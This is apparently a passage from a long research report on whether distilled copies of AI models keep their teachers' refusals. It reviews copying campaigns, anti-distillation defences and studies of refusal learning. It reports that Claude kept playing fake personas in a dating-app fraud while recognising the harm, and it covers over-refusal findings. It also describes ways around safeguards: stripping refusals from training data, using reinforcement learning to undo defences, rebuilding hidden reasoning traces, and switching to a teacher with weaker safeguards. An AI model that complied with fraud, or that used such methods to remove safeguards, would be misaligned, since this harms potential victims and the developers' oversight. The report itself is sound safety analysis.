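The copier also chooses which model to copy. During a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If one company's answers made copies irritatingly cautious, a copier could presumably switch to another's just as fast. Restrictions have the same weakness. 许 (2026) writes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, that Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt defences like its own because copiers can otherwise turn to a less protected model.

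Some copiers train the student on the teacher's grades instead of its prose. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from scores on its own text and doesn't need to see anything Claude wrote, so it can't learn from the reasons and values stated in Claude's answers. Claude's grades might still favour careful answers, but only where the copier's criteria allow it.

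### The chat data of 2023

Copiers have publicly deleted refusals from training data before. In early 2023 university researchers trained Vicuna, one of the first open chat models, on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Volunteers soon published a version of such conversations with the refusals removed. Eric Hartford, a software engineer, did the same to the data behind another open model, WizardLM, which left about 55,000 of its 70,000 examples. He released models trained on the remaining examples as "uncensored".

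These volunteers also deleted moralising remarks, which weakens the case for putting stated values into answers. They were looking for sentences like "I don't want anyone to get hurt." Hartford gave up more than a fifth of his data to remove such material, presumably including many useful answers, and evidently thought the loss was acceptable.

But the deletions worked under favourable conditions. The students started from LLaMA, a language model with no chat training, so nearly all of their refusals had to come from the data. A copier today usually starts from a chat model that already refuses some requests, and deleting refusals from the extraction data doesn't remove that existing tendency to refuse. The volunteers also looked only for caution that a reader could see. Nobody seems to have checked whether the uncensored models kept any of ChatGPT's harm avoidance, which might have remained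 in the wording of the other answers.

### What later training removes

Refusals that get through the filter generally hold up poorly under later training. Ordinary fine-tuning can erode both refusals and harm avoidance, and Qi and colleagues found that a very small amount of deliberately harmful training does far more damage.

Much less is known about reinforcement learning, although a serious copier will almost certainly use it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics and found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. Distillation widened the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

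Javaheri and colleagues also tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the teacher's answers so that students learn less from them. The three American agencies recommend a similar measure, changing the responses sent to suspected copiers. The researchers applied the defence at strengths that cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered answers were weaker immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, the students of the two less damaged teachers almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which made the teacher very bad at mathematics.

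These experiments don't show that training would remove inherited caution in the same way. Their reward measured accuracy in mathematics, which the defence had damaged, so the training kept pushing the student to repair it. A reward for working code doesn't measure whether a model would help with a weapon, so it puts no direct pressure on refusals in either direction, and any loss of refusals would be a side effect.

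The side effects of training can be large, though. After training on mathematics and coding, OpenAI's model showed hardly any benefit on agent tasks from its documents about well-behaved AIs. The improvements that lasted in Anthropic's models did so through training that rewarded harmlessness, which a copier has little reason to reward. The evidence favours the companies' view that inherited caution would fade, but nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would take a student that had learned refusals from its teacher and train it further with rewards for code alone.

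### Which copiers inherited safeguards could affect

A company that makes a smaller copy of its own model can put refusals into the training data, so inherited safeguards would be only a convenience. Restrictions on access don't affect such a company.

Its customers may copy the model with permission. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and some other developers offer tools for authorised distillation, and a business might use them to make a small model for handling insurance claims. The business doesn't want to remove safeguards, but it may not think to include harmful requests in its training data, and it may have nobody to test what the copy refuses. It could help if the copy learned caution from the ordinary answers, but blocking unauthorised copiers would not help this business.

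A developer cannot restrict access to a model whose parameters it has published. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a researcher at the American institute Ai2, describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from open Chinese models, and Ai2's own Olmo models as distilled from a mixture of open and closed ones. A developer who wants copies of its open model to be careful has to rely on what the model writes and whatever the copiers choose to add.

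Inherited safeguards at most delay a copier who wants a model that never refuses, because removing them takes little work compared with running a large campaign.

The argument from control is weakest when the copier doesn't care whether a safeguard stays, because such a copier could remove it but often won't bother. Suppose the teacher's scripts back up records before deleting them. To remove the habit, the copier would have to notice it, rewrite working code, and check that the code still worked, and the student would end up slightly worse at its job. The habits in the imprinting study were even harder to notice.

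This reply has two limits. First, an indifferent copier can lose a safeguard by accident, by filtering the data to keep only working code or by later training the copy on something else. Second, a copier can stop being indifferent, for example if users complain that the copy declines harmless requests. A company may also not care about refusals in ordinary coding but care a great deal about them in computer security. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, and a student that refused to discuss attacks on software would waste much of that effort. So inherited safeguards are most likely to last where they don't interfere with the copier's goals, and those may not be the areas where they are most needed.

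### The defences of October and November 2026

Anthropic announced on 12 October that new defences had cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company measured the number of "reasoning tokens" that copiers extracted, as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so the figure doesn't cover the ordinary answers that copiers still collect.

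The remainder could also be large in absolute terms. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. If all of them had been reasoning traces, a 99% cut would still have left nearly 30,000 a day.

Anthropic protects Claude's hidden reasoning with three layers of defence. It restricts who can reuse the reasoning and in what setting, so new accounts can't edit the earlier part of a conversation. Two-stage classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning, and they block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and it admits that doing nothing would be easier for a developer, because copiers are customers.

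OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company trains its models to decline requests for their hidden reasoning, scans inputs and outputs, and looks for groups of accounts that work together. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports the company's internal test results. Attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

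*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the attackers in these tests were AI models that changed tactics in response to what they saw and had only the information available to an outside user. The two Astra models differ in more than their defences, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the new safeguards alone. OpenAI also gave no figure for how often it blocks legitimate requests, whereas Anthropic did.

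Some of the burden falls on honest developers. If their software shortens or edits the earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's API now discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI's new usage policy also forbids using its models to write tasks, grade answers or select training data for a competing model. This covers copiers who use the teacher only as a grader, which nothing put into the teacher's answers could do.

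A teacher's safeguards can restrict access too. Anthropic prevented its model Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite the company's account of how this frustrated a rival that wanted to improve its own model's cyber skills. The safeguard worked because the copier got no answers to train on, so it didn't need to pass to the copy. But this is practical only in a few dangerous subjects. For example, a request for a complete proof could come from a mathematician or a copier, and leaving out steps would hurt both.

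### What full reasoning traces add to a copy

Both companies focus on reasoning traces because they believe a student model learns more from full traces than from the summaries that users see. 许 reports that Anthropic tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a model to repair. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed on about 44% more problems, though it still solved most of them.

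OpenAI compared two students that started from the same model. Their teacher, a model of about the level of GPT-6 Astra, worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student learned from summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other from the full text, and both then received a light round of reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores, in percent, that 日本時事新聞 reports. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another test of cyber skill. The budget is the limit on how much the student could write while reasoning.

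| Test | Reasoning budget | Further training? | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 tokens | No | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 tokens | Yes | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | about 16,000 tokens | Yes | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 tokens | No | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 tokens | Yes | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests when it could reason at length. When its reasoning was kept short it did worse, perhaps because it had learned to write at length and ran out of space. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits how much skill a copy gains, and the figures support that for a copier who can let the copy reason at length. The later training made a bigger difference than the full traces did. It raised the summary student's score on SEC-bench Pro by 29 points,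 while full traces added about 8 points once both students had received that training.

Javaheri and colleagues found that the advantage of full traces could disappear altogether. They rebuilt approximate traces from the summaries and final answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, then trained a small Llama model on them. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model did about as well at mathematics as one trained on the real traces. The rebuilt traces didn't have to match the hidden ones, as long as they made the student good enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

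These results differ from OpenAI's, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. Javaheri and colleagues used students of at most three billion parameters and tested only mathematics. OpenAI used a much stronger teacher, harder tasks and only light reinforcement learning. As far as the reported set-up shows, its student trained on summaries did not learn from rebuilt traces. Hiding traces probably makes a copy worse at long, difficult tasks, but a copier with enough computing power may be able to recover much of the lost performance.

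### Hidden reasoning and the weighing of harm

All of these scores measure skill, but a trace may also contain a model's fullest reasoning about harm. If someone asks about a chemistry experiment that is probably innocent, the answer might be two careful paragraphs, while the trace covers who could be asking, what could go wrong and how much detail is safe to give. A student trained on the trace could learn how to reason this way, whereas one trained on the answer learns only the result.

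Anthropic reduced misbehaviour in its models much more by training on replies with fuller deliberation than by training on plain examples of good conduct. If reasoning traces contain more of this deliberation than answers do, a company that hides the traces to stop others from copying its model's skills also withholds the text most likely to make a copy careful.

People debating these defences seem to have overlooked this conflict. O'Shei (2026) raises the nearest objection in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, arguing that people running AI agents need the traces to notice when an agent has stopped following orders. That objection concerns the teacher's users rather than the people a copy might harm. The companies could measure this conflict with students they have already trained. They could check whether the student trained on full traces refuses more harmful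 requests than the student trained on summaries, or gives up more of its objective to keep people safe.

The difference may be small, because most of what copiers collect is code, and a trace about sorting a list isn't about refusals. Distilled reasoning models also do poorly on adversarial requests, which suggests that training on full traces doesn't guarantee a safe student. A trace can set out the dangerous details of a request before the model decides to decline it, so a student could learn those details along with the decision.

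If a copy does lose some of its caution, however, the copier's later training is unlikely to restore it. Rewards for correct answers push a student to recover skill it missed by learning from summaries, as happened in mathematics, but they don't push it to recover a habit of thinking about bystanders. Using another model to rebuild the traces wouldn't help much either, because that model supplies its own deliberation, and in the imprinting study a rewriter's tendencies could outweigh the teacher's. Hiding traces might therefore reduce a copy's caution permanently, even if the copy later recovers its skill.

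A developer could avoid some of this by giving the reasons in the visible answer, as Claude did in the advice data that worked well in Anthropic's training. It could also write summaries that keep what the model thought about harm and leave out the technical results. In the open-model version of their experiment, Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt traces from summaries that described every step and included key results, so summaries without those results should reveal less of the model's skill. They would also be less useful to users who read them to check the model's work, and a copier could still discard them.

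## Do harmful requests reach the data that copiers collect?

The missing-data argument depends on the assumption that a copier's data contain no harmful requests. That is probably nearly true for prompts the copier writes. But several Chinese companies reportedly also collected conversations that ordinary users had started, and some of those users probably asked for something Claude refuses.

### What the campaigns were after

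Anthropic has published figures for two rounds of campaigns. It named three companies in February 2026. In September it named seven and gave the number of exchanges for five of them, where an exchange is one request and its reply.

| Company | Report | Exchanges | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, "censorship-safe" text |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
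| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September (May to July) | over 151 million | Reasoning traces on software engineering and long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | September (May to July) | over 23 million | Reasoning traces, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | September (14 days in July) | over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, partly from users of coding tools |
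| Zhipu | September (17 days in June and July) | over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading of data |
| Xiaomi | September (20 days in March and April) | over 400,000 | Better versions of its users' chats and coding sessions |

Most of this is technical work, as the missing-data argument assumes.

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI give a total of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, but no count for each campaign. They list a broader range of targeted skills than Anthropic does: software engineering and mathematics for Moonshot and coding for StepFun (which Anthropic doesn't name), but also customer-service dialogue for Alibaba, and legal work, coaching and creative writing for DeepSeek. A copier that wants a good coach or customer-service agent may well include upset or unreasonable users in its prompts, and the teacher will presumably decline some of their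 requests.

Even a purely technical campaign of this size would contain some harmful requests. If one in a million of Alibaba's 151 million requests was harmful, there would be about 150. So the premise is almost certainly false if it means that no harmful requests reach the data, but 150 examples might be too few to affect the student.

The counts also overstate how much of Claude's text a student learned from. In most of its exchanges, Zhipu asked Claude to clean up text that Zhipu had already extracted. And a coding agent can make dozens of requests during one task, so an exchange is often only part of a training example.

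### How far to trust the figures

All of these accounts come from a company that says it was copied or from agencies of the US government. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, calls Anthropic's earlier counts "provider-reported allegations", which nobody has independently verified. It gives 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The later figure of 151 million is compatible with that count if traffic afterwards averaged a little over two million exchanges a day, which is below the peak Anthropic reports.

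Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state newspaper Global Times, quote China's Ministry of Commerce as calling the accusations groundless and threatening to respond if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the American agencies provided no evidence. The complaint has some merit, since the agencies list models and skills without showing how they know. The agencies also write that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

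The companies have said little in response. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek didn't answer a query sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

There is independent evidence for the general practice, but not for the counts or the fake accounts. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. Alibaba researchers, for example, openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

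The content of the prompts and Claude's replies matters more to the question of inherited refusals than who copied whom. Anthropic presumably has the text of many of the exchanges it counted, so it could work out how often Claude refused, but its two reports don't include that number.

### Conversations that users started

According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. It saved at least some of this traffic and used it for training.

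DeepSeek also relayed requests, but it picked them from people using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, then replayed their sessions through Claude to make training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract developers whose sessions it could replay.

Other companies obtained conversations that people had meant to have with Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had logged them from third-party apps and routing services. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to harvest the customers' exchanges.

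None of these companies wrote the prompts, so none could be sure the prompts were harmless. The traffic that DeepSeek and Xiaomi collected came largely from coding tools and probably resembled the traffic in the coding campaigns. Moonshot's customers and the people whose transcripts SenseTime bought could have asked about anything.

Some of the traffic Anthropic describes was far from harmless coding exercises. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Engineers using DeepSeek were building a police system that checked people's movements against police records. Anthropic presents these cases as leaks of sensitive data and doesn't report whether Claude refused any of the requests.

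There is some outside evidence that the relaying happened. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, repeats a press report that China's internet regulator summoned all seven companies and is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. The regulator has not decided on a penalty, and neither company has commented publicly. The investigation doesn't confirm the accusation, but the regulator evidently didn't dismiss it.

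Harmful requests in the data don't always come with refusals, though. Anthropic's September report also covers a fraud in which Claude played invented people on a network of dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The fraudsters' instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, whose operators often save their customers' exchanges and sell them. Nobody has shown that these messages were sold. If they were, the buyer got a large set of harmful requests that Claude had answered, and a student model trained on them would learn to comply with such requests.

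### An estimate of the refusals

Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has said what share of the relayed requests was harmful, so any estimate depends on a guess. The table applies three assumed rates of harmful requests to Moonshot's ten days of traffic, rounded up to 300,000 requests. The other assumptions are that Claude refused 80% of the harmful requests and that Moonshot saved a random tenth of the exchanges.

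| Assumed share of harmful requests | Harmful requests | Refusals by Claude | Refusals Moonshot saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 24 | about 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 240 |

Moonshot could therefore have collected almost no refusals in those ten days or well over two thousand, depending on the rate and on how much it saved. Anthropic describes the ten days as one instance, so the total for the whole campaign may be several times larger. But filters outside the model would have blocked some harmful requests, leaving no refusal to learn from.

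Claude also declines some harmless requests by mistake. One such mistake per thousand requests would add about 300 refusals, more than the middle row gives for harmful requests. A student trained on both kinds of refusal might learn to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

The refusals would also be rare in the training data. If Moonshot saved all 240 refusals in the middle row and trained on them along with the rest of its 23 million exchanges, they would make up about one example in 96,000. Whether that is enough for a student to learn to refuse depends on how many refusals it needs, and on whether their number or their share of the data matters more.

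### What survives the filter

Nobody outside these companies knows which exchanges they kept. The published Chinese work that Reuters reviewed suggests that developers choose carefully. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 bilingual examples from them. It also reports that Alibaba's researchers refined and scored the American models' answers before training on them. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction as paying once for answers to hard questions and keeping the useful ones. Developers who select answers this way would seldom keep a refusal.

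These projects were much smaller than the campaigns in Anthropic's reports, and a company with 151 million exchanges may filter more crudely because it can't have people read them all. Zhipu, for instance, had Claude score and filter training data. Anthropic doesn't describe the instructions Zhipu used. If Zhipu told Claude to reward working code, a refusal would score badly. If it asked more generally for the best reply, Claude might well have scored a refusal of a harmful request highly.

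Xiaomi's process would have removed more of the harmful requests. Xiaomi had Claude turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges and, in some cases, write both the developer's request and the model's reply. A request that Claude makes up to imitate a developer is very unlikely to be harmful, whatever the original users asked for.

The refusals most likely to survive filtering are probably small ones within a successful task. Suppose a user asks an agent to build and publish a website, and the agent does so but declines to put a live password in the public code. The site works, so a filter that checks the result keeps the whole session, including the refusal. Such refusals could have occurred in the relayed traffic, where Anthropic found live credentials for several Chinese companies and a Russian government database. Declining to publish a password is far milder than refusing to help with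 a weapon, but it shows a student model that it can decline part of a request.

### Evasion to order from DeepSeek

DeepSeek clearly collected more than skills when it had Claude write "censorship-safe" text. Anthropic calls these texts "alternatives" to questions about subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, so they could have been evasive replies or safer versions of the questions. Either would help teach a model to change the subject. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were of this kind.

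A copier will include forbidden subjects in its data when it wants its own model to avoid them. A company that wanted its model to refuse weapons requests could send Claude a few thousand of them and keep the refusals. That would cost very little compared with a campaign of millions of exchanges.

But DeepSeek specified the avoidance it wanted and used Claude as a writer, much as it might have hired people, so it wasn't copying a habit of Claude's. If its model did learn to avoid these subjects, it learned this from DeepSeek's instructions, and Claude's own training contributed little beyond fluent text. A developer who hopes its model's refusals will spread can take some comfort that copiers don't object to avoidance as such. But copiers want to choose the subjects, and those DeepSeek is known to have chosen were political.

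### How Zhipu avoided stronger safeguards

Zhipu, by contrast, ran a campaign for cyber skills before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. Its researchers used public lists of software flaws to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that they could train on the solutions.

Zhipu's employees tried Claude Fable first. Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt until they gave up. They then turned to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model solved the problems, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

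Anthropic refers to "safeguards" rather than refusals, so filters outside the model may have done much of the blocking. Even if Fable itself wrote thousands of refusals, Zhipu wanted solutions and had no use for them. Most likely, Zhipu threw them away and its student model learned nothing from them.

Zhipu may have got what it wanted elsewhere. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports Anthropic's warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos, a more restricted Anthropic model, at hacking. It is unknown how much of that skill came from distillation.

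This case is worse for inherited refusals than the one in the missing-data argument. Capture-the-flag exercises are a normal part of security training, but the same requests can help an attacker, and they are close enough to misuse that Fable's safeguards interfered. Zhipu's data therefore probably contained requests that a cautious model would decline. A copier that switches teachers until one answers ends up with sensitive requests paired almost entirely with helpful replies. Such data would favour the compliant toy model of the two in the missing-data argument.

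## Does a copy learn to refuse when refusals are in its data?

Moonshot may have collected only a few of Claude's refusals through its relayed traffic, or several hundred. The earliest experiments suggested that a student model can learn to refuse from a small number of examples. But those experiments started with models that had never learned to refuse, while today's copiers usually start with models that already have.

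### Early imitators of ChatGPT

In the months after ChatGPT appeared, several groups released cheap copies of it and reported that these came close to the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had shared online. They filtered out duplicates and non-English text but left ChatGPT's refusals in.

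Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but its knowledge had not improved. On a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA.

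The copies seemed to pick up ChatGPT's caution along with its style. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to elicit abusive continuations, they wrote less toxic text than plain LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues explain that the copies had learned to abstain as ChatGPT does, and they recommend imitation to anyone who has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying for training data.

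This is weaker evidence about refusals than it sounds. An automatic tool scored how toxic the text was, and nobody tested whether the copies would refuse to help with a weapon. There was also no comparison with a student trained on a less careful teacher's outputs. LLaMA had learned from raw web text, so polite conversation from almost any source would probably have made it less abusive.

Later work casts doubt on both findings. Copies do now gain ability, as the models trained on Claude's reasoning traces did. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less safe than its starting model on every safety test. But R1 was itself much less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini, so that result doesn't show what effect a safer teacher model's refusals would have had.

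### How many refusals a student needs

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, deliberately added refusals to training data. They turned 2,000 hostile questions from a public Anthropic collection into instructions, had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, most of which were refusals, and reviewed the replies by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and trained LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture.

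Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. As few as 100 examples made its replies less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 improved them substantially. Its general ability didn't suffer. With 2,000 examples, however, the model was over-cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds.

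The refusals also depended on phrasing. Models trained to refuse questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained to refuse instructions. A model's answers about its opinions were also a poor predictor of what it would write when instructed. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would argue for the claim when told to.

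It matters to a copier whether the student needs a certain number of refusals or a certain share of refusals in its data. Bianchi and colleagues' experiments can't show which, because they always used 20,000 ordinary examples. When they added 500 refusals, about one example in 41 was a refusal. At that share, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would have to include more than half a million refusals, but the middle estimate is that it saved 24 in ten days.

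A later experiment suggests that the share of safety examples in the training data matters, at least for over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained newer models on 256 of the same safety examples, lightly rewritten, and 1,024 ordinary ones, so safety examples made up a fifth of the data. Llama-3.1-8B then wholly or partly refused about 60% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues had seen a similar rate with eight times as many safety examples, but these made up only one-eleventh of their data. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and scoring.

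### Thousands of refusals that made students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on the replies alone. These replies contained more refusals than anyone copying a model would collect by accident. The researchers hoped that the student models would refuse more reliably in languages that safety training tends to neglect. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, including four of the training languages.

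The table gives the percentage of test prompts that drew an unsafe reply. o1-mini's own figure was 3.1%.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

With all the replies, Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points, and it stayed near 20% in repeated runs. Qwen's smaller rise was also consistent. Llama's rise could be chance, since its rate was slightly below the starting model's in three further runs. However, more of the replies in those runs were incoherent or beside the point. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA made little difference. Larger students also got worse. The share of unsafe replies from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 3% to 12%.

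Part of the explanation is that many of o1-mini's replies were not plain refusals. Zhang and colleagues had another model sort them, and it labelled 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at length. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini mentioned the motorways and the fall in unemployment, then insisted that nobody could separate these from his crimes. The trained Gemma model had learned to discuss the subject, but not o1-mini's limits on what to say about it. Its reply had a similar structure but presented some of Hitler's ideas as themes that had appealed to Germans at the time.

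When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen only on the simple refusals, both became safer than they had been at the start. This is the best evidence that the kind of refusal matters, but this restriction also cut the data by 43% and apparently dropped the remaining 10% of replies, which would include any in which o1-mini had complied. The researchers did not train a student on a random selection of the same size.

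Gemma's rate still more than doubled with simple refusals, so borderline replies can't fully explain the increase. All three students also lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics, and switching to simple refusals didn't restore them. Zhang and colleagues suspect forgetting, in which narrow training overwrites what a model already knew. That would explain the contrast with 2023. Raw LLaMA had no refusals to lose, while Gemma already replied safely to most of these prompts, so learning to imitate another model's refusals could easily displace better replies.

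### Learning from a teacher's reasoning about safety rules

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, tries to teach a student when to refuse as well as how. The developer gives a reasoning model a prompt and the safety rules that apply to it, and the model reasons about the rules before answering or refusing. The developer then uses another model to discard bad replies, and trains the student to produce the reasoning and the reply from the prompt without the rules. The developer often follows this with reinforcement learning.

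Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven teachers and six small chat models as students. The students became harder to trick. An automated attacker that kept revising its request succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 68% of the time before training and 18% after. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate fell from 88% to 68%.

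Students were still less safe than their teachers, and a better teacher didn't reliably close the gap. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but some of their students were less safe than those of smaller teachers. However, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half of its general ability after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

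The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight replies to each harmful prompt and found that, in many cases where a single reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. To find out where the unsafe ones came from, they measured how far the student had moved from its starting model over the course of a reply:

D = (1/L) Σ KL(student ‖ starting model)

L is the number of tokens in the prompt and reply, and each KL term measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. D tended to be lower for unsafe replies, meaning that when the student complied, it wrote much as its starting model would have. Its internal activations were also closer to the starting model's.

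Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the remaining unsafe behaviour comes from the starting model. They therefore had the student write eight replies and kept the one whose activations least resembled the starting model's. Compared with taking a single reply, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, and it still worked after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores by 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge, so distance from the starting model doesn't reflect safety alone. Still, different starting models trained on the same reasoned refusals will probably retain different amounts of compliance with harmful requests.

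A copier would not get data like this by accident, since the method needs harmful prompts, written rules and the full reasoning that companies now hide. Even a trainer who wants the copy to learn refusals has to prepare the data carefully. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes rewriting the prompt for DeepSeek-R1 because its safe answers could otherwise teach student models to overthink or to be inconsistent. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that two of the three sets of safety reasoning it compared made a student model noticeably worse at hard mathematics.

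### Do reasons make refusals carry further?

Pathmanathan and Huang compared their students only with the same models before training, so we can't tell from their results whether bare refusals would have worked as well. Kim and Kim tested this on models with no chat training. They had a larger model rewrite each of their 256 safety replies in three forms: a refusal with no reason, a reason with no refusal, and both together. When asked how to blow up a house, a student trained on reasons alone replied that this is illegal and could kill people, without saying that it couldn't help.

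The table shows how often each student complied. The tricky requests come from four tests that include disguised or adversarial wording. The last column covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a high figure there is good.

| Student | Training replies | Direct harmful requests | Tricky harmful requests | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal only | 2% | 25% | 48% |
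| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 6% | 20% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 2% | 21% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal only | 1% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 6% | 15% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 0% | 16% | 49% |

Adding a reason to the refusal made it generalize better. Mistral's compliance with tricky requests fell from 27% to 16%, and Llama's fell by 4 points. Dropping the refusal sentence and keeping the reason preserved nearly all of this benefit and greatly reduced over-refusal, but led to a few more replies to direct harmful requests. Reasons that named the particular danger reduced over-refusal more than general ones did, with a similarly small increase in those replies.

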